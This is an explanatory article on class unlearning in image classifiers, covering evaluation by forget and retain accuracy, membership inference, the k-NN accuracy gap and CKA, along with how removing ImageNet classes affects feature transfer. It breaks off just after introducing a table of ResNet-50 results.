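# Class unlearning in image classifiers and the transfer of learned features to new tasks

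## Removing classes from a trained image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Almost all current ones are neural networks. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights until its answers mostly match the labels on many example pictures. Class unlearning is the attempt to remove some of those labels from a trained network, leaving it roughly as it would have been if it had never been trained on pictures with those labels. It is part of machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch.

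The usual large-scale example is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nearly everything in this subject depends on dividing such a network into two parts. All the layers except the last form the *encoder*, which turns an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its feature vector. The last layer is the *classification head*, which turns the feature vector into 1,000 class scores. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) writes the classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where x is the image, h the encoder and g the head. In ResNet-50 the head is a single linear layer, g(z) = Wz + b, and the matrix W has one row of weights for each class. W holds about 2 million of the network's roughly 25.6 million weights.

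With this layout, changing only the goldfinch row of W and its constant in b is enough to stop a network from ever answering "goldfinch". The encoder would still compute exactly the same features, including those that distinguish goldfinches from other birds. Whether this should count as unlearning depends on the purpose of the removal.

### What counts as removal

Class removal divides the training images into a *forget set*, which holds the images of the classes to be removed, and a *retain set*, which holds all the others. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025; journal version 2026) typically uses a forget set of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, or about 128,000 photographs. The *original model* is the classifier trained on all 1,000 classes. An unlearning method alters its weights to produce the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the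 retain set only. Because no forget image influenced the retrained model, unlearning is judged by how closely the unlearned model matches it.

Unlearning a class is a different problem from unlearning individual images, although researchers often apply the same methods to both. In sample-level unlearning, the label and most of its images stay in the training set, so a model retrained without the deleted images still classifies most of them correctly. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) deleted a random tenth of the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and retrained the network. The new network classified 94.5% of the deleted images correctly, about the same as its 94.3% on ordinary test images. When a whole class is deleted, the retrained model classifies none of that class's images correctly, because it has seen no examples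 of the label.

Methods also differ in the strength of their guarantees. Exact unlearning produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted data, and the obvious way to do this is to retrain from scratch. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the retraining needed by splitting the training set into shards and training a sub-model on each. Deleting one photograph then requires retraining only the sub-model that used it. If a class has photographs in every shard, removing that class affects every sub-model, and most of the saving is lost. Grouping the images by class when the shards are built avoids this.

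Approximate unlearning briefly adjusts the original model to try to bring it close to one retrained without the removed classes. Some methods come with formal certificates, but the early ones covered only linear and logistic regression. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) points out that later ones still rely on assumptions that deep networks rarely satisfy. Approximate unlearning therefore generally comes without a guarantee for a network like ResNet-50, and someone has to test whether it worked.

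### Why delete a class, and why not simply retrain

Privacy law is the reason papers give most often for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request the erasure of their personal data, and papers usually cite the California Consumer Privacy Act as the American counterpart. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models built with unlawfully processed data. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a regulator may order the erasure of part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, and the possibility of retraining bears on whether erasing the model is proportionate. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a commentary on the same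 opinion, describes erasure as potentially complex, technically, once a model has learned from the data.

Privacy requirements justify removing classes less clearly than the literature tends to suggest. According to *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), class removal fits real privacy requirements better than sample removal does, because an organisation may have to eliminate a whole category of data. That is true when the class is a person, as in the example in *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) of a face-recognition service that deletes someone on request. It hardly applies to 100 random ImageNet classes, many of which are animals and household objects. Experiments of that kind are best read as stress tests of the technique.

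Other reasons for removal apply more naturally to whole classes. A service's own policy may prohibit a category, a case that Cai and colleagues also mention. If one supplier provided all the pictures of a product line and the licence lapses, the class has to be removed. The data may also be bad. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had ecologists review the 13,450 images of wild animals in ImageNet-1K's validation set, which cover 269 classes. They found that 12% of the images were incorrectly labelled, and more than 90% in some classes. These figures come from validation images, so they do not apply directly to the training images, but an owner who found that many errors in a training class would have good reason to remove it entirely.

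Retraining does not meet every one of these needs. Cai and colleagues found that a new classifier trained on a retrained model's features can often still recognise the deleted classes, which is little help to someone who asked a face service to stop identifying them. Retraining does guarantee that the deleted images no longer influence the model, and where that is the aim, the objection is how long it takes. Kim and colleagues timed the removal of 100 random classes from ResNet-50 on a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. Retraining took 4,666.7 minutes, a little over three days. The four methods that use only the forget set took between 24.7 and 34.3 minutes, roughly 135 to 190 times faster. Methods that also use the retain set, to protect accuracy on the remaining classes, fell in between: most took 330 to 914 minutes, and plain fine-tuning on the retain set took about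 1,200. Three days on one card is not prohibitive for a single deletion, but retraining becomes impractical when requests keep arriving, since each requires a new run, or when the model is much larger than ResNet-50.

### Testing the outputs

Most evaluations of approximate methods look at the model's predictions, as *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes. The two basic measurements are *forget accuracy*, the share of images from the removed classes that the model still labels correctly, and *retain accuracy*, the same share for the remaining classes. Researchers measure both on the training images and on unseen test images, which gives four numbers per model.

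The table shows the four percentages that Kim and colleagues report after removing 100 random classes. The last row shows pseudo-labelling, which briefly trains the original model to give each forget image the most likely label among the remaining classes.

| Model | Forget accuracy, training images | Retain accuracy, training images | Forget accuracy, test images | Retain accuracy, test images |
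|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 75.6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 1.0 | 76.9 |

On these figures, pseudo-labelling looks successful. In half an hour, it reduced forget accuracy from 79.2% to 1.0% and barely lowered accuracy on the other 900 classes. Strictly, the goal is to match the retrained model, not to maximize retain accuracy, so the 79.5% retain accuracy is 3.5 points too high, though few users would object to that.

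Forget accuracy and retain accuracy need to be read together. In the same experiment, gradient ascent, which pushes the network towards *wrong* answers on the forget set, reached a forget accuracy of 1.5%, close to the pseudo-labelling figure. But its retain accuracy on training images was 11.4%, so the network had also lost most of its ability to classify the remaining classes. To catch such cases, Kim and colleagues combine the four numbers into one score. For each number, they express the gap to the retrained model as a fraction and subtract it from 1. They then multiply the four results, so a perfect match scores 1. Pseudo-labelling scores 0.94 and gradient ascent 0.12.

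### Membership inference

The other standard test, the membership inference attack, comes from privacy research and is used to infer whether a particular image was in the training set. It relies on networks' tendency to be more confident about images they trained on than about similar images they did not. Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier to distinguish retain-set images from unseen test images by the confidence of the network's predictions. They then apply it to the forget set, and the score is the percentage of those images that it classifies as unseen.

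This design is sensible for single images. A deleted photograph of a dog closely resembles other dog photographs that were never in the training set, and if unlearning worked, an attacker should be unable to tell the deleted photographs from the unseen ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a random tenth of the images deleted, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny ran a strong modern attack on the retrained networks. It scored 50.0% at separating deleted images from test images, the score expected from guessing.

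The comparison fails when a whole class is removed. The attack has learned to detect slightly lower confidence on classes that the network classifies well. When the network no longer gives the right label for a class at all, the attack classifies nearly all of that class's images as unseen. The retrained model therefore scores 100, but any model that suppresses the removed labels scores about the same, regardless of what else remains in it. Pseudo-labelling scores 99, and gradient ascent scores 98 even though its network no longer works on most of the remaining classes. Of the nine approximate methods that Kim and colleagues tested, eight scored 87 or more, and only random labelling, at 8, clearly failed. They conclude that a confidence test designed for single samples may be unsuitable for checking whether a class has been removed.

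An attack designed for class unlearning does find traces of the forgotten class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues observed that a retrained model, shown images of a class it never trained on, does not spread its predictions evenly across the other classes. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles classifies most of them as trucks. They therefore trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from the network's truck score alone, then ran it on automobiles. With the retrained networks, it classified 90.1% of automobiles as trucks. The share was only 6.5% with SalUn, an unlearning method that updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. It was 9.7% with SCRUB, which trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on retained images and disagree on forgotten ones. A network can therefore stop predicting "automobile" and still score automobiles in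 a way that reveals it was trained on them. This attack still uses only class scores, however.

### The part that the tests leave out

A classifier can pass the usual unlearning tests even when only its head has changed. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) showed this with a deliberately superficial method in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*. To remove one class from a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, they froze the encoder and retrained only the head to imitate the original model's outputs with the removed class's score set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds, around 30 to 60 times faster than the five published methods they compared it with. Forget accuracy fell to zero, test accuracy held up, and the method beat all five on membership inference. Because the encoder was frozen, it still computed every feature it had originally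 computed for the removed class.

This is arguably good enough for a classifier that only outputs labels, but trained encoders are also reused for other tasks. Someone who wants to classify furniture or bird species but has too few images to train a network from scratch commonly takes an encoder trained on ImageNet, discards the 1,000-class head and fits a new classifier to the features. Some services release the features directly, and Cai and colleagues point out that recipients can use them to train new classifiers, including ones for the deleted classes. Forget accuracy, retain accuracy and membership inference are all measured at the head, which these users don't use, so they don't test the encoder directly. A direct test would have to run the encoder on other datasets, as the k-NN gap does to compare it with the retrained model's encoder.

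## How the k-NN accuracy gap is measured

A k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) classifier stores labelled images as feature vectors and gives a new image the most common label among the k stored images closest to it. Kim and colleagues run this classifier twice on a dataset not used to train the network, once with the unlearned model's encoder and once with the retrained model's. The k-NN gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

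### The procedure

The dataset used for the test is called the *downstream dataset*. For each model, the test has six steps:

1. Discard the classification head and freeze the encoder, so that no weight changes from here on.
2. Run every image in the downstream dataset through the encoder and keep its feature vector. In ResNet-50 this is the output of the average-pooling layer.
3. Split the vectors at random, 80% to 20%. The larger part keeps its labels and serves as the reference set. The smaller part is the test set.
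4. For each test image, find the five reference images at the smallest cosine distance.
5. Give the test image the majority label among those five. A tie goes to the class with the lowest index number, though Kim and colleagues report that ties were rare.
6. Count the share of test images that received their correct label. This is the *k-NN accuracy*.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the distance.

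If A(m, D) is the k-NN accuracy of model m's encoder on downstream dataset D, then

gap(D) = | A(unlearned, D) − A(retrained, D) |

A gap of zero means that the two encoders have the same k-NN accuracy on the downstream dataset. As with retain accuracy, the goal is to match the retrained model.

Other researchers choose k and the weighting of votes differently. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced the DINO training method, gives closer neighbours more weight and gets its best accuracy at k = 20. *Masked Swingers* (2026) starts from a grid of 144 combinations of k and weighting and keeps the best one. The choice affects the models' accuracies more than their ranking. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) compares an encoder trained on cuneiform signs with one trained on ImageNet. From k = 1 to k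 = 20, the cuneiform encoder's accuracy rises from 13.7% to 17.0% and the ImageNet encoder's from 6.1% to 8.4%. The cuneiform encoder is more accurate at every k, but its lead varies between 7.7 and 8.9 points. A gap measured at k = 5 is therefore not quite comparable with one measured at k = 20, but fixing k in advance stops anyone from tuning it to suit one model.

### A worked example

Suppose each encoder produces two numbers per image instead of 2,048, the reference set holds three sparrows and three gulls, and k is 3. The retrained encoder places a test image of a gull at (1, 1), and the unlearned encoder places it at (3, 2). To keep the arithmetic short, both encoders place the reference images at the same points, which real encoders would not do.

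| Reference image | Vector | Cosine with (1, 1) | Cosine with (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (2, 1) | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| Sparrow | (3, 1) | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Sparrow | (1, 0) | 0.707 | 0.832 |
| Gull | (2, 3) | 0.981 | 0.923 |
| Gull | (3, 4) | 0.990 | 0.943 |
| Gull | (0, 1) | 0.707 | 0.555 |

With the retrained encoder, the three nearest neighbours are two gulls and a sparrow, so the majority vote is "gull", which is correct. With the unlearned encoder, they are two sparrows and a gull, so the vote is "sparrow". If the test set has ten images and both encoders get the other nine right, the accuracies are 100% and 90%, and the gap is 10 points.

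### The three downstream datasets

Kim and colleagues use three datasets, and Lee and colleagues follow them with the same k = 5.

Office-Home has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 classes and four styles: photographs, product pictures, clip art and artworks. Many of the objects are closely related to ImageNet classes, but not all of the images look like ImageNet photographs. The dataset tests whether the features still distinguish common objects despite these differences in style.

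CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Of the three datasets, it depends most on fine distinctions, because its classes differ in details such as bill shape or wing colour. An encoder that could only recognise that an image shows a bird could not tell the species apart.

DomainNet-126 has 126 classes in four styles: clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. Like Office-Home, it tests broad categories across styles, but it has nearly twice as many classes.

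The original ResNet-50 scores 80.3% on Office-Home, 43.4% on CUB and 84.0% on DomainNet-126. Random guessing would score about 1.5%, 0.5% and 0.8%, respectively. The 80/20 split of CUB leaves roughly 47 reference images per species and 2,358 test images, so each test image accounts for about 0.04 percentage points of accuracy.

Kim and colleagues describe one 80/20 split for each of the two mixed-style datasets. If that split pools the four styles, a sketch of a chair can have other sketches of chairs among its neighbours, so the encoder can get a high score without matching sketches to photographs.

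The test also works only if the encoder's features transfer. Lee and colleagues omitted it for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, because even the original model scored below about 5% on the downstream datasets. Accuracy that low has little room to fall, so a small gap would be uninformative.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning

People who reuse an encoder usually either train a new linear layer on its frozen features or fine-tune it, which means training the whole network further on the new dataset. When researchers train the linear layer as a test, they call it a *linear probe*. People rarely classify with k-NN when they reuse an encoder, and k-NN, linear probes and fine-tuning can lead to different conclusions about the same encoder.

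k-NN detects whether images of the same class lie close together, and it treats every direction in feature space alike. It can therefore miss information that is present but faint. Suppose an encoder produces three numbers, of which the first two describe the background and range up to 10, while the third is +1 for gulls and −1 for sparrows. A gull at (10, 2, 1) has a cosine of 0.98 with a sparrow at (10, 2, −1), which shares its background, and only 0.75 with another gull at (6, 8, 1). k-NN will mostly sort these images by background. A linear probe can ignore the first two numbers and separate the species perfectly.

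The linear probe can also miss information that k-NN picks up. Because it separates classes with flat boundaries, it can fail on a class whose images form two separate clumps with another class between them. But for unlearning, the faint signal is more worrying, because k-NN accuracy on a set of birds may fall a long way while a probe could still recover much of the information.

Fine-tuning can find signal that both frozen tests miss. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), the best linear probe on a frozen medical encoder reached an AUC of 0.605, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and fine-tuning the same encoder reached 0.840. But fine-tuning also changes the encoder being tested. With enough downstream data, even a badly damaged encoder could become accurate, so high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the useful features survived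 the unlearning or the new training rebuilt them.

The best evidence on how well k-NN accuracy predicts linear-probing and fine-tuned accuracy comes from Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*. They tested 26 encoders trained on ImageNet without labels, using ImageNet and eleven other datasets, including CUB. On ImageNet, k-NN and linear probing ranked the encoders almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Fine-tuning agreed least with the other tests, with an average correlation of 0.79. Even so, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet predicted the encoders' fine-tuned ranking on the other datasets better than fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet did.

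This supports using k-NN as a low-compute substitute for a linear probe, but there are three reasons to be careful about applying it to the gap. First, the correlations concern rankings, and Marks and colleagues warn that the tests do not predict absolute performance. The gap is an absolute difference, so a 3-point k-NN gap does not imply a 3-point gap after fine-tuning, or even with a probe. Second, the 0.99 correlation holds for features that Marks and colleagues first rescaled to have similar spreads, which made a large difference for some encoders. Cosine distance evens out the lengths of the vectors but not the spread of individual features, and Kim and colleagues mention no such rescaling. Third, none of the 26 encoders had been through unlearning, which may well disturb features in ways that ordinary training does not.

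Small differences deserve particular caution. When *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) compared k-NN and linear probes on the same frozen encoders, three pairs of training runs that were within one point of each other changed order between the two probes. Several gaps in the unlearning literature are also about one point.

An older objection applies to frozen tests in general. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports the argument from the masked autoencoder paper that linear probing did not correlate with fine-tuning or transfer, because it undervalues strong nonlinear features. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Marks and colleagues trace much of this to the type of network. Vision transformers did better under fine-tuning than their probe accuracy would suggest, and two training methods showed the same shift when moved from a ResNet-50 to a transformer. The objection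 is therefore probably weaker for the ResNet-50 experiments that make up most of the work on this gap.

The k-NN test is fast and involves very few choices. It has no learning rate, number of epochs or random starting weights for a new layer, so two laboratories using the same encoder and split should get the same result. For the related task of labelling every pixel in an image, *Towards In-context Scene Understanding* (2023) found that nearest-neighbour retrieval varied ten times less between runs than fine-tuning did, and that it predicted the fine-tuned results well across 14 models. Kim and colleagues report that the k-NN test on CUB took 17 seconds, while measuring forget and retain accuracy on ImageNet took 1,002 seconds.

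### What the absolute value hides

The gap measures how far the unlearned encoder's k-NN accuracy is from the retrained encoder's, but not whether it is higher or lower. The direction matters a lot when retraining itself lowers transfer, which happens when the removed classes resemble the downstream ones.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues removed the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to the birds in CUB (Top-100 forgetting). The retrained model's k-NN accuracy on CUB was 23.9%. The original model scored 43.4%, a gap of 19.5 points from the retrained model, and the model produced by gradient ascent scored 3.0%, a gap of 20.9 points. The two models are therefore about equally good by this measure, even though the original has forgotten nothing and gradient ascent destroyed nearly all the useful features.

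A signed measure separates the two cases. One option is the share of the retraining drop that the unlearned model reproduces:

share = (A(original) − A(unlearned)) / (A(original) − A(retrained))

The share is 0 if the encoder transfers as well as it did before unlearning, and 1 if it has lost as much as the retrained one. Values between 0 and 1 mean too little has changed, and values above 1 mean the encoder has lost more than it would through retraining. Kim and colleagues do not report this share, so the values in the table are calculated from their published accuracies for CUB. Besides gradient ascent, the table includes two methods that work directly on the features. DUCK pulls each forget image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class, and contrastive unlearning mixes the forget images in among the retained ones.

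| Model | k-NN accuracy on CUB (%) | Gap (points) | Share of the retraining drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.4 | 19.5 | 0 |
| DUCK | 33.6 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| Retrained | 23.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 13.7 | 10.2 | 1.52 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.0 | 20.9 | 2.07 |

DUCK and contrastive unlearning have almost the same gap, but DUCK went half as far as retraining and contrastive unlearning went half as far again. (The paper prints a gap of 9.2 for contrastive unlearning, which does not match its own accuracies.)

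The share is negative when unlearning improves transfer. In Lee and colleagues' version of this experiment, the original model scored 43.0% on CUB and the retrained one 22.8%. The model unlearned with their method, Erase at the Core, scored 45.5%, which gives a share of −0.12.

Dividing by the retraining drop works only if retraining lowers accuracy. With Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, Lee and colleagues removed 100 random classes and found that the original and retrained models both scored 74.39% on CUB, so the share is undefined. A tiny difference is worse, because it gives a share that looks meaningful but isn't. After removing the bird-like classes from ResNet-50, they measured 80.28% on Office-Home for the original model and 80.50% for the retrained one. Pseudo-labelling, at 79.24%, would get a share of −4.7, although all three encoders are within 1.3 points of each other. In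 such cases, the signed accuracy gap is more useful than the share.

The 19.5-point drop on CUB is much larger than the uncertainty Kim and colleagues report. In their experiments with 100 random classes, the 95% intervals on CUB were within ±0.3 points for both the original and the retrained model.

Lee and colleagues also report a similar signed scale, the Information Difference Index from Jeon and colleagues, which estimates how much information the later layers still carry about the forgotten labels. Its direction is the reverse of the share's, with 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original. Negative values mean that a model has lost too much of this information.

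### CKA, the companion measure

Even a share of exactly 1 would not prove that an encoder resembles the retrained one. Adding noise to the original encoder until its accuracy on CUB fell to 23.9% would make both the gap and the share perfect. Accuracy depends only on how many votes came out right, not on which neighbours cast them. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a Rottweiler, one of the forgotten classes. Its nearest neighbour is another Rottweiler in both the original and the retrained encoder, but its second nearest is a black-and-tan coonhound in the original and a Labrador retriever in the retrained encoder.

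Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. The standard definition for neural networks comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Run the same n images through both encoders and write the features as matrices X and Y, with one row per image. Then K = XXᵀ is an n × n table of the dot products between every pair of images according to the first encoder, and L = YYᵀ is the same table for the second. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, measures how far the two tables vary together:

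HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that subtracts the averages. CKA rescales this so that the overall size of the features does not matter:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The result ranges from 0 to 1, though Kim and colleagues multiply it by 100. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. This is the comparison k-NN makes between two images, applied to two whole sets of similarities.

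If each encoder produces a single number per image, with an average of zero, CKA reduces to (x·y)² / ((x·x)(y·y)), where x and y are the two encoders' lists of numbers. For two gulls followed by two sparrows, suppose one encoder gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which sorts them by species. A second gives (−2, −2, 2, 2), which groups the images the same way, so its CKA with the first is 64 / (4 × 16) = 1. A third gives (1, −1, 1, −1), perhaps sorting by background, and its CKA with the first is 0.

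The comparison must ignore flips, rotations and uniform scaling because the retrained model starts from new random weights. Its 500th feature has no particular connection with the original model's 500th feature, even if the two encoders group images in the same way. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA can match corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier measures failed.

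On CUB, after the removal of the bird-like classes, CKA with the retrained model was 69.7 for the original model and 20.1 for gradient ascent. CKA therefore clearly separates two cases that the k-NN accuracy gap does not distinguish. Since the original model has forgotten nothing, an unlearned model's CKA should be compared with the original's score, not with zero. DUCK, at 78.2, is only modestly closer to the retrained model than the original was.

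However, CKA does not measure how useful the features are. Contrastive unlearning had a CKA score of 5.2, well below gradient ascent, but its k-NN accuracy on CUB was more than four times as high. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared CKA with the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, across 18 models and five kinds of medical image. The rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.86, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable. Kim and colleagues report both and combine them into a single score.

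Low CKA values need careful interpretation. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA is biased upwards when there are many features relative to the number of images. By an approximation they cite, two unrelated sets of 2,048 random features would score about 15 out of 100 on the 11,788 CUB images. Real features are strongly correlated with each other, which lowers the score expected from unrelated features, as the 5.2 for contrastive unlearning confirms. Even so, gradient ascent's 20.1 is weak evidence of resemblance. A debiased version of CKA gives unrelated features a score near zero. Murphy and colleagues also cite work showing that shifting the features of one subset of images can change CKA a great deal without changing what the network does. This matters here because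 several unlearning methods shift the features of the forget images as a group.

Published CKA values also differ in what they compare. Kim and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, so a high value counts as success. Lee and colleagues use linear CKA to compare the unlearned model with the *original* one on test images of the forgotten classes, so a low value counts as success. The formula that Kim and colleagues print squares the terms and leaves out the square root, so it would not generally give 1 for a model compared with itself. Their tables do give 100 for the retrained model against itself, which suggests that the error is in the printed formula and not in the calculation.

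## What retraining without the classes does to transfer

An encoder retrained without some of its classes usually transfers a little worse than the original, sometimes much worse and occasionally better. The k-NN gap is measured from the retrained encoder, so an unlearned encoder must show the same change, whether a loss or a gain, to score zero. The best guide to this change is older research on pretraining, which trains a network on a large source dataset such as ImageNet so that others can reuse its features.

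### Which source classes help

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on many reduced versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned each resulting network on other tasks. One task was detecting objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The network trained on all 1,000 classes scored a mean average precision of 58.3 out of 100. A network trained on 500 randomly chosen classes scored 57.1, and one trained on all 1,000 classes with half the images in each scored 57.0. Halving ImageNet lowered the score by little more than a point, and it hardly mattered whether whole classes or images from every class were removed. With only 125 classes, the score fell to 50.6.

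Huh and colleagues then removed every ImageNet class that falls under one of PASCAL's 20 categories, which left 771 classes. The network pretrained on these classes scored 57.8, only half a point below the full network, although pretraining had included none of the classes it had to detect.

They also found that unrelated classes can do harm. They split ImageNet into 522 classes of mostly inanimate objects and 478 classes of mostly living things. For each half, they compared a network trained on that half alone with a network trained on all 1,000 classes, whose last layer they then retrained for the half in question. The network trained on the half alone was more accurate both times. When they split the classes at random instead, so that similar dog breeds fell on both sides, the network trained on everything was more accurate. Extra classes seem to help when they resemble the ones that matter.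 (With long fine-tuning of all layers, the object half did benefit from the living things, but not the other way round.)

It is hard to measure the effect of a single class by removing it alone. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and losing one of them barely changes the features. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, got around this by training 7,540 ResNet-18 networks, each on a different random half of the classes. At about 30 minutes each, that is some 3,800 hours of computing on a single graphics card. They fitted each network to the downstream task and defined the influence of a source class C on a downstream image t as

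Infl(C → t) = E[ f(t; S) | C in S ] − E[ f(t; S) | C not in S ]

Here S is the set of classes a network was trained on, f(t; S) is the probability that the resulting classifier gives to the correct label of t, and E is the average over networks. Suppose networks trained with the ostrich class give the correct label of a bird picture an average probability of 0.62, and networks trained without it give 0.58. Then the ostrich class has an influence of 0.04 on that picture.

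The most helpful classes mostly resembled the downstream ones. For the bird class of CIFAR-10, they included ostrich and bustard. Others helped through shape or colour alone, such as starfish for images with a similar outline and rapeseed for yellow-green ones. When Jain and colleagues removed the most helpful classes and retrained, accuracy fell far more than when they removed random ones. Removing the most harmful classes raised a linear probe's accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 87.6% on Oxford-IIIT Pets, but changed it by 1.2 points or less on eight of their eleven datasets. These are the best results over different numbers of removed classes, which inflates the smaller gains.

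Their results on Birdsnap, a dataset of 500 bird species, indicate what to expect on CUB. A network trained on all of ImageNet reached 38.4%. A network trained only on the ImageNet classes directly related to Birdsnap's species in WordNet, the word hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels, reached 26.7%. Either training on the other classes also produces features that help with birds, or a network trained on so few images is worse at everything.

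Ranking classes by influence takes thousands of training runs. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranks them with far less computation, by running the downstream images through the original classifier and counting how often it predicts each ImageNet class. The method then drops the classes that the classifier rarely or never predicts. It could leave out 40% to 80% of ImageNet's classes without losing downstream accuracy. Eight established methods of discarding training data, none of them designed for transfer, did not significantly improve on random choice.

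### Unlearning as a way to improve transfer

If some classes harm a downstream task, unlearning them might improve it without the cost of retraining. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, tried this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Their method continues training the original model on the retain set, with a penalty on large weights:

minimise L(θ; retain set) + γ‖θ‖₁

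Here θ is the network's weights, L is the usual classification loss, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes unimportant weights towards zero. In their other experiments, Jia and colleagues found that networks with many zero weights forget more under brief fine-tuning.

They removed 100, 200 or 300 harmful classes, froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on Oxford-IIIT Pets and SUN397, a scene dataset with 397 classes. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent.

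| Classes removed | Pets, retrained | Pets, unlearned | SUN397, retrained | SUN397, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 85.70 | 85.70 | 46.55 | 46.55 |
| 100 | 85.79 | 85.83 | 46.97 | 47.20 |
| 200 | 86.10 | 86.12 | 47.14 | 47.25 |
| 300 | 86.32 | 86.26 | 47.31 | 47.37 |

The unlearned models improved on the original in all six cases and came within 0.23 points of the retrained ones. They also took about half as long: for 100 classes on the pets data, 35 minutes against 72. (Retraining took only about an hour because the network was small and the training pipeline very fast.)

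These results are weak evidence of forgetting, however. The original model was never more than 0.76 points from the retrained one, so an encoder that had forgotten nothing would also have scored close to the retrained model. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the removal. A control run with the same penalty on all 1,000 classes would help settle that.

### Choosing classes that the downstream task needs

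A test of forgetting, by contrast, needs classes whose removal should change the encoder substantially. Unlearning research usually chooses classes at random, which rarely achieves this. For example, ImageNet-1K has 59 bird classes. A random 100 classes will include about six of them, and the retrained network can still learn about bills, wings and plumage from the fifty or so that remain. Kim and colleagues found a CKA of 88 between the original and retrained encoders after random removal, measured on ImageNet images. An unlearning method that left the encoder unchanged would therefore already be close to its target, the retrained encoder.

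Their alternative is Top-N forgetting, which removes the N ImageNet classes most similar to the classes of a downstream dataset. They select the classes as follows:

1. Run the images of both datasets through the encoder.
2. Average the feature vectors within each class, so that every class has a single vector.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the average vectors of the ImageNet classes and those of the downstream classes.
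4. Rank the ImageNet classes by similarity and put the top N in the forget set.

For Office-Home, they first take the ImageNet classes most similar to its 65 classes and then add the next 35 to make 100.

Class averages have served this purpose before. *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning* (2018) compares whole datasets by the Earth Mover's Distance between their class averages, which is the least total movement that would turn one set of points into the other. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that the features for that comparison came from a separate network, trained on a collection some 300 times larger than ImageNet. It suggests that features from the source model itself may capture the transfer process more precisely. Kim and colleagues' selection also needs no outside network.

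Similarity is only a proxy for influence, though, because a class can be similar to a downstream image and still make the classifier less accurate on it. Jain and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog that their classifier often mistook for a horse. When they removed ImageNet's "sorrel horse" class and retrained, the classifier got the picture right more often. Still, the most helpful classes in their experiments were mostly related to the downstream task, so Top-N forgetting should usually remove classes that the task relies on.

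### What the retrained encoders lose

The table shows the k-NN accuracies (%) that Kim and colleagues measured for ResNet-50. In the last three rows, each figure comes from a different network, because each downstream dataset has its own list of related classes.

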